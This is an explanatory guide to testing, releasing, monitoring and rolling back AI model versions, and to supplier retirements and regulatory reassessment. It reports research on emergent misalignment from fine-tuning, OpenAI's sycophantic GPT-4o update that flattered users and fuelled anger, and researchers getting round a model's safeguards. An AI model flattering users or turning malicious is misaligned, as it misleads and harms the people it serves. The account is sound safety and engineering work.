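(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Two equally good versions would produce a value this high in only about 0.55% of comparisons (p ≈ 0.0055). An exact calculation, which treats the 42 cases as coin tosses, gives about 0.8% and is safer when only a few cases change.

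Testing both versions on the same questions removes the chance that one version gets a harder set. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 questions and got the same totals, 912 and 894, the p-value would have been about 0.17, and most teams would have attributed the difference to chance.

So version 3.4 is very probably worse on questions like these. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from about 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. A company that had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to one point would have to reject the new version, or at least run more cases, because the true loss could well be larger.

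McNemar's test doesn't measure how much the failures matter. The 30 broken cases might contain clumsy sentences or wrong refund amounts, and someone has to read them to find out. The result also applies only to questions like those in the test set, which may be out of date. A high p-value is weak evidence that nothing changed. With 100 questions instead of 1,000 and the same rates, the company might see three breaks and one fix, which gives a p-value of about 0.3 and could be mistaken for chance.

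A decline is harder to detect when the model's answers vary randomly, because some cases will break and others will be fixed even if nobody has changed the model. If this added 20 broken cases and 20 fixed ones, the same shortfall of 18 would give a p-value of about 0.047. The company can reduce this noise by running each question several times and comparing the versions' pass rates question by question.

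An overall figure can also hide a group of users who are much worse off. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 questions are in Spanish:

| Questions | Version 3.3 passed | Version 3.4 passed | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (60) | 52 (87%) | 39 (65%) | 14 | 1 |
| All others (940) | 860 (91.5%) | 855 (91.0%) | 16 | 11 |
| Total (1,000) | 912 (91.2%) | 894 (89.4%) | 30 | 12 |

For most customers the new version is about as good as the old one, but Spanish speakers now get a wrong answer about a third of the time. If the new version had answered 20 more of the other 940 questions correctly, the total would have gone up and the version might have passed the gate. The company should decide in advance which groups to report separately and include enough cases from each. If it looks at 50 groups afterwards, a few will probably look worse by chance.

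### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change how it responds outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions that had little to do with the training. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a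 slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so skimming the training data may not reveal the problem.

The team also mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But a pattern of activity inside the model, which the researchers link to toxic characters in the pre-training text, rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. A gate that relies on questions alone may therefore pass a model that has already started to change. The team also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

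Later work gives reasons for caution about how general the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. They conclude that the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found across four open models that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, while fine-tuning on synthetic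 questions and answers made from the same documents did.

For a company that fine-tunes on real support chats, weaker refusals are therefore probably a bigger concern than broad malice. *Unforgotten Safety*, a 2025 paper on preserving safety training, reports that attacks on two older small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless data (school maths problems, film-review sentiment and code). *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning a model on the harmless examples most similar to harmful ones in the model's internal representations weakened its safety behaviour.

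A standard jailbreak benchmark can miss misalignment. When Rao and colleagues ran one on their misaligned model, it gave no strong signal, because the model's responses to harmful questions had barely changed. The misalignment appeared in its answers to ordinary questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. After any fine-tuning, a gate should therefore include both harmful requests and innocent ones from outside the product's subject, and report the worst results as well as the average.

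### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run many tests and still misjudge the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

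The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked good when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had these results:

- Offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
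- In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations, the ones that could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

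OpenAI gave users' positive reactions more weight than testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". Those reactions were also less independent as evidence than they looked, because the company had used user approval as part of both the training and the testing, and people often approve of flattery. A release check needs at least one measure that the model wasn't trained to raise.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch even if it could not measure them precisely, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a version before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI later halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026, over safety concerns its researchers had raised.

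### Shadow running and staged release

Test questions never quite match what customers ask, so careful companies also try a new version on live traffic in two steps.

In shadow running, the software sends a copy of each live request to the new version, while customers see only the old version's answers. The team can then compare speed, cost, error rates and the answers themselves with no risk to customers. Shadow running uses roughly twice as much computing, and it works less well in long conversations, because the customer's later messages respond to the old version's answers. An agent also needs its tools disconnected or simulated. Otherwise the broadband company's shadow version might issue a second credit to everyone who complains about an outage.

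In a staged release, often called a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version's answers. The company should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that nobody switches between the two halfway through a conversation. It should also base the size and length of each stage on the problems it wants to catch. In the broadband company's change record, version 3.3 handled 10% of chats for about 18 hours before everyone got it. If 1,500 chats arrived in that time, the new version answered only 150, and a fault affecting one chat in 500 would have had about a 74% chance of not appearing. The company would have needed about 1,500 chats on the new version for a 95% chance of the fault appearing even once, and one odd answer among 1,500 is easy to miss.

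### Drift monitoring and alerts

A live version can drift in two ways. The first is configuration drift, a departure from the approved baseline, which CCC-07 requires organisations to detect. A company can catch much of it by repeating the servers' hash checks regularly after start-up.

Input drift happens when the system stays the same but its users change. A company can measure it with the population stability index, which credit-card lenders have long used. For each category of request, the company subtracts the old share from the new share, multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. Suppose that after a storm the broadband company's mix of chats changes like this:

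| Topic | At release | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Outages | 30% | 50% | 0.102 |
| Other | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

Lenders usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as worth investigating and anything higher as a major shift. These thresholds are only conventions. A value of 0.17 means that the tests before release gave too little weight to questions about outages, not that the assistant is getting worse. It makes sense to score the assistant again on those questions.

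The company can also check the live system's answers directly by sending it the same few hundred test questions every hour. This can catch problems in both categories, including some that don't change any hash. Each alert needs a threshold and a named person who must act on it. Thresholds shouldn't be too tight. An hourly check with a 1% false alarm rate will raise nearly two false alarms a week, and with 20 such checks, staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

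### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave some users worse answers from August to early September 2025. Anthropic attributes this entirely to faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. None of the company's usual checks caught these faults.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user who had reached a wrong server would probably keep being sent back to it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

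On 25 August, a misconfiguration on the servers that use Google's TPU chips caused the second fault. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude picks each token from only the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

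Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed a decline in the quality of Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users started complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback until late in the month.

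The faults were not in the weights, so a hash check on them would have found nothing. The faults affected particular servers and models, and 0.8% of requests is too few to noticeably change most averages. Monitoring that broke the results down by server type would have had a better chance of detecting them. Anthropic said that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

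Some of the same difficulties returned in 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints that spring to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked it, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
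- On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. The bug got through human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The line had passed weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

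None of the three altered the model itself, so HITRUST's change requirement might not have applied to them. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure what each contributes. For changes that might reduce quality, it has added gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

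### What makes rollback possible

When a fault does get through, the quickest remedy is usually rollback, which means returning the live system to an earlier approved version. It is harder than it sounds. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, began the full rollback on Monday, and needed about 24 hours to complete it without causing new problems. A company can only roll back quickly if it has prepared for it:

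- It has kept every item in the old baseline. A system prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one, so restoring only the weights can create a combination that nobody has tested.
- It has servers ready. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and loading them across a whole fleet takes time. Keeping the old version running on some machines during a staged release lets the team switch traffic back in minutes.
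- The old version can read whatever the new one has stored, such as conversation histories or notes about customers.
- Someone has the authority to act, and knows which measurements should trigger a rollback.
- The old version is still safe to use. If the update closed a security hole, going back reopens it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's auditors cover some of this under AIS-07, checking that the provider uses a separate environment to test security fixes for its model-serving software and releases those fixes with support for rollback.

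A rollback can also be incomplete if the fault has not been fully diagnosed. Anthropic reversed its token-selection change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September 2025, but did not do so for Opus 3 until 12 September, after it noticed user reports that fitted the same fault. It then rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

Rolling back a model does not undo what the faulty version has already done. If version 3.4 generated answers promising 200 customers a credit, the company still has to decide whether to pay them. To find those customers, it needs a log that links every answer to the version that produced it.

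### A gate on internal use

Most release gates apply before customers get a model, but a developer's own staff can start using it earlier. This matters most when they use it to build the next model, because a flaw could carry over before anyone outside the company has tested for it. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and said the company might lengthen its own.

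A waiting period only gives evaluators time, so its value depends on what they test before it ends. The rule is also voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

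## Changes made by an outside model supplier

A deployer that builds on a supplier's model usually does not hold the model's weights. Its software sends a model name with every request, and the supplier decides which model that name refers to. The supplier can swap in a newer model, retire the old one on an announced date or, in an emergency, switch it off the same day. Without the weights, the deployer cannot roll back to a version the supplier has withdrawn. The product can also change without any action by the deployer, so the change does not trigger the deployer's own change process.

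### Fixed names and moving names

Some model names refer to one fixed version. OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for example, is the snapshot of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. Using such a name is called pinning the version. Other names are aliases, which the supplier redirects as it releases new models. Google points gemini-flash-latest at its newest Gemini Flash release, which may be a preview or experimental model, and emails customers two weeks before each switch.

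It isn't always obvious from a model's name whether the version is fixed. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, gemini-2.0-flash was an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, so a customer who wanted a fixed version had to include the "001". Google also says that its stable models "usually don't change", which isn't a guarantee.

### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it, after which requests to that version fail. OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods, as does Anthropic in *Model deprecations*. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated in June 2026, sets no fixed notice period for stable models.

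| Supplier | Minimum notice | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews, and less for any model if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon and Google set their own dates on the platforms they run |
| Google (Gemini API) | "Advance notice", with no number of days | 2 weeks for previews. Listed shutdown dates are the earliest possible ones |

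Suppliers don't always keep to these minimums. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. It gives no reason in its list of retirements.

Anthropic gives close to its minimum notice before retiring a model. It announced on 23 November 2026 that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. For most of its current models, it also gives an earliest possible retirement date, about a year after release. A deployer should therefore probably plan to change models about once a year, and sooner if it adopts a model late in its life.

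Deployers that buy through an intermediary may have less time before a model is withdrawn. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the date when the data company's customers would lose access to Claude Opus 4, more than six weeks before Anthropic's own date of 15 June. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check for themselves which dates apply.

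A fine-tuned model is harder to replace. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with the models they came from, and its self-serve fine-tuning service, which is closing, will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. A company that used the service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 will lose its model on 14 January and won't be able to fine-tune a replacement there. Sometimes the supplier recommends no replacement at all, as when OpenAI withdrew its video model Sora 2 with six months' notice (OpenAI, *Deprecations*).

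### Different behaviour under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI sold under the same name. On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

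Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, showed that the tests couldn't support that conclusion. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the June version did better, because it nearly always guessed "not prime" while the March version nearly always guessed "prime". Much of the apparent decline in programming came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. In a later version of the study, which mixed primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

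The criticism matters less to deployers than to a debate about intelligence. A product that passes the model's code straight to another program will break when formatting marks appear, even if the code inside them is better than before. Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison through OpenAI's standard service, because OpenAI scheduled the March version for retirement in March 2026 and the June version for October 2026.

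Later work found differences between companies selling the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and statistically compared the answers with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave answers that differed. Quantisation is one possible cause, but customers see only the model's name, so they may not know whether a service has used it.

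Pinning the model version would have helped with an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but not with Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025, because the servers, filters and software around a pinned model can still change.

Suppliers also change what customers can control. Anthropic has removed three settings from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, including temperature, which adjusts how random the model's answers are. Requests that use them return an error. A deployer that had set the temperature to zero for more consistent answers has to remove the setting and test again.

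### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely in the second week of June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains.

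The government had reviewed a report from Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore some US organisations' access to Mythos 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, after 19 days.

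No notice period could have helped, since Anthropic itself had only hours' notice. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that customers discovered "without warning" that a government decision could switch off a critical vendor. The decision had no published criteria and no defined path to reinstatement.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter to block the technique in the Amazon report, and blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security firm that had tested Fable 5 on 11 June and used it again under the same name on 1 July might have received some answers from the older model, so it had good reason to repeat its tests.

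The suspension was unusual and affected only two models, one of them just days old. Customers who still had a working configuration for an older Claude model could switch back to it. A broader order or the failure of a supplier would remove that option.

### What frameworks ask of each side

HITRUST's element on release notes puts the duty on the deployer. Assessors sample model changes and look for evidence that someone read the notes for each upgrade. Reading them takes little effort and is useful, because they can reveal a removed setting or a new default before it causes a fault. But a deployer can only read what the supplier chooses to publish. The element also refers to the organisation "upgrading", so a company could argue that it doesn't apply when a supplier redirects an alias to a new model. That company would still struggle to show that it tested and approved the new model before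 deployment, which the rest of the requirement calls for.

The Cloud Security Alliance's control CCC-05 is about the agreement between the two sides. Changes that directly affect a customer's environment should happen only on explicitly authorised requests, within the terms of the service agreement. In its guidelines for auditing model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance interprets this fairly strictly:

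- Notice: the provider tells customers about changes that affect the quality, speed or function of the model's answers.
- Authorisation: it has a documented procedure for getting customers' consent to such changes first, and auditors check whether it logs that consent.
- Versions: customers can stay on a specific version or reject an update that affects performance.
- Guarantees: auditors look for contract clauses that limit changes incompatible with customers' existing software.

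Published retirement policies fall short of CCC-05. Suppliers promise notice, and customers can refuse updates for a while by pinning a model version, but they can't refuse a retirement. An auditor who read CCC-05 literally would have trouble passing a large supplier on its public terms alone.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors check that each sampled agreement defines an authorised request, that the customer tracks terms the supplier changes on its own, and that staff record unplanned service changes as incidents. The guidelines for CCC-06 include the supplier's name and model version in the customer's baseline, along with any centrally managed prompt templates and system instructions, which the guidelines for model providers don't mention. The customer should review that baseline whenever a supplier retires a model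 or changes its default behaviour.

### A procedure for deployers

A deployer can prepare for most supplier changes with four measures.

The deployer should pin the model version by using the most specific name available, keep that name in one configuration file under change control, and log the model name returned with each answer. It also needs a list of every product that uses the model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and OpenAI includes any shutdown date in the model information that software can request. Checking that field daily is more reliable than depending on emailed notices, which may go to an employee who has left.

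The deployer should run its release-gate cases regularly on the pinned model version as well as on candidate versions, since the pinned version's behaviour can change too. It should also store the cases and prompts itself, outside the supplier's systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tools and stored prompts, and customers who kept their only copies there had to move them.

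A deployer can prepare for a supplier's changes by qualifying a second model. This means putting the model through the release gate with its own version of the prompt, and setting up a working account with enough capacity to use it. With testing and approval already done, the deployer can switch within hours. A second model from the same supplier protects against a retirement, and one from another supplier also protects against an order or outage that affects the whole company. The deployer has to maintain two prompts and rerun both sets of tests. The Cloud Security Alliance also expects customers to rehearse how critical work would continue without the AI service, which might mean returning the work to staff for a few days.

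**Put the terms in the contract.** Useful clauses cover:

- a minimum notice period for retirement, in days, that also binds any reseller
- notice of changes to filters, defaults and settings under an unchanged model name
- release notes that describe known declines as well as improvements
- the right to leave, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the supplier withdraws the model for any reason, including a government order

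Sixty days is not long once testing begins. Suppose an insurer uses Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise claims and follows Anthropic's recommendation to move to Opus 5.5:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 November | Anthropic announces the retirement. The insurer opens a change record and reads the migration guide |
| 4 December | First test run with the existing prompt, on Opus 5.5 and the second model |
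| 18 December | Second run after prompt edits, then approval |
| 5 January | Staged release begins |
| 14 January | All claims go to Opus 5.5 |
| 22 January | Requests to Opus 4.5 start to fail |

For eight days, the insurer can run all its claims on the new model and still return to the old one. After 22 January, it can fall back only to the second model. If the first test run goes badly or staff are away over Christmas, it will lose those eight days.

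### What a small customer cannot obtain

Most small customers accept a supplier's standard terms online and have nobody to negotiate with. They can pin a model version, maintain tests and qualify a second model, but they are unlikely to get a right to approve changes, a longer notice period or compensation for a forced migration. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a retired model on dedicated capacity arranged through its sales team. It publishes no price for this, and reserved servers rarely make financial sense for a product with a few hundred users.

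Size and status also affected who regained access in June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 before the controls ended. De Mooy notes that nobody has published the criteria for such lists, and argues that smaller firms and researchers will never have the standing to negotiate a place on them.

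A small deployer that can't accept this dependence can run an open-weight model and keep its own copy of the files, which no supplier can retire or alter. It then has to pay for servers and patch the software itself, and it may have to use a less capable model. But an open model that passes the deployer's tests can be a good choice for the second model, because it will still be available if the main supplier's service stops.

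## When a changed model must be assessed or approved again

The approvals described so far come from people at the company making the change or at one of its customers. Some models also need an outsider's approval before use, and that approval covers a particular version. A hospital can buy software that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs because a regulator or an accredited assessor examined that version's test results. The manufacturer will want to retrain the model as more X-rays come in, and each retraining produces a version that nobody outside the company has examined.

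Regulators differ on which changes to a model need a new approval, and some now let the manufacturer settle part of this question in advance. Requiring approval for every change would lead manufacturers to save up improvements and release them rarely, but without any new approvals, the original would soon describe a product that no longer exists.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring carry out the assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, and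 medical devices follow the procedure in medical device law.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity, or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

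The Act's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it but aren't binding, set a slightly lower threshold than the definition does. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and the recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider that retrained a model and couldn't tell whether its accuracy had suffered would need a new assessment under the recital's wording, but could argue from the definition that it didn't need one.

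Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and few high-risk products are likely to learn this way. More often, the manufacturer retrains the model and ships a new version, which the exception doesn't obviously cover. The manufacturer can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, whether software or staff carry them out. That reading seems sound, but no regulator has had to apply it yet.

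The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change either provision. It also clarified that, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to systems already on sale by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A provider can therefore keep selling new copies of the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the rule gives providers a reason not to change an old model, even one that would benefit from retraining.

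Different rules apply to general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission gave an indicative test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model itself. The test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning rarely uses that much. The broadband company's 6,200 support chats might contain about 1,000 tokens each, so training on them three times would take 19 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold, some 270,000 times as many.

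Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model has changed. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 wrong answers, and that training would also fall far below the threshold. The threshold spares small firms from documenting a model they didn't build, but it doesn't determine whether they have substantially modified a high-risk system.

### Predetermined change control plans in the US

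The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

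The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report. A plan has three parts:

- Description of modifications: a short list of specific changes, with the performance the manufacturer expects from each. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every customer gets the same version.
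- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The pass marks have to be in the protocol before any retraining starts.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to if the manufacturer makes all of them.

The FDA uses invented devices to show the limits of these plans. One device reads chest X-rays and, if a feeding tube may be in the wrong place, moves the patient to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on new images to find more misplaced tubes, and to extend it to more makes of X-ray machine. The manufacturer does both, passes the tests in the protocol and releases the update without a new application. It then uses the same images to train the software to spot collapsed lungs, and the new function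 works as well as the original. The change still needs a new application, because the plan didn't include it and the FDA never considered the risks of using the software for that purpose.

A manufacturer can also breach its plan while making a change the plan covers, for example by skipping a test or missing a pass mark. The guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorised plan is legally binding. A device changed in breach of its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order against the manufacturer.

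The FDA also covers more kinds of update than the EU's exception for learning systems. A plan can include changes made by people, by software or by both. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on how much the model may change.

### Models in banks

US regulators expect banks to validate the models they use to set credit limits, detect fraud and estimate losses, which means having people who did not build a model check it. The regulators don't approve most of these models individually. For 15 years the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, under which banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes.

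The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators on 17 April, replaced it. The new guidance does not call for an annual review or list changes that require revalidation. The timing and depth of validation depend on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes". A bank that uses a model for a new purpose should consider further analysis, and one that adapts a supplier's model should evaluate its adjustments as part of validation. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use a model before validation is complete, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

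Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. So it covers a credit-scoring model that a bank retrains once a year, but not a customer-service chatbot whose supplier may replace the underlying model at two months' notice. The bank has to decide for itself what checks the chatbot needs. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

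### Certificates and government cloud services

HITRUST's two-year certificate stays valid only if the company's business and its security policies, practices and controls don't change significantly in a way that might stop it from meeting the criteria. A new model version doesn't obviously count as such a change. A company that documents, tests and approves a replacement model as HITRUST requires will probably keep its certificate, and the assessor will review the replacement afterwards as part of a sample of changes. The company is more likely to need to talk to HITRUST before moving the product to a different cloud platform.

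FedRAMP uses NIST's general definition of a significant change as one that is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Cloud companies used to need a government agency's approval before making such a change, but in 2025 FedRAMP began replacing approval with notification. Companies report moderate ("adaptive") changes within ten business days of finishing them and give 30 business days' notice before starting "transformative" ones. A change that would move the service into a higher security category still needs a new assessment.

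FedRAMP gives adding a model to an AI service it has already authorised as an example of an adaptive change, provided that government data doesn't go to any new service. This makes sense for a programme concerned with where data goes and who can reach it. But an agency could learn about a new model up to two weeks after it went live, and could tell little from FedRAMP's classification about whether the model gives worse answers or is easier to jailbreak.

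| Regime | What triggers a new assessment | Who carries it out | What the company can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | Changes planned in the first assessment |
| FDA, medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The FDA | Changes in an authorised plan |
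| US banking guidance | No fixed trigger | The bank or an outside firm it hires | Not applicable |
| HITRUST | A significant change in the business or its controls | An approved assessor | No formal route |
| FedRAMP | A move to a higher security category | An independent assessor | Most other changes need only notification |

### One retraining under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It trained the software on images from five hospitals. A sixth hospital buys it and gets too many false alarms, because most of its X-rays come from portable bedside machines. The company wants to retrain the model on 20,000 of this hospital's images.

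In the US, a company without a plan would almost certainly have to apply again, since the whole point of the retraining is to change how the device performs. With an authorised plan, it works through the following steps:

1. It confirms that the plan lists retraining on new images from the same kind of patient. If the portable machines aren't among those the device already supports, the plan has to include them too. It must also allow an update for one hospital, if that is what the company intends.
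2. It sets some patients' images aside for testing, where the staff who train the model can't reach them. The FDA also wants test data to come generally from several sites that supplied no training data, so images from the sixth hospital alone won't do.
3. It labels the images as the protocol requires, for example by having three radiologists read each one.
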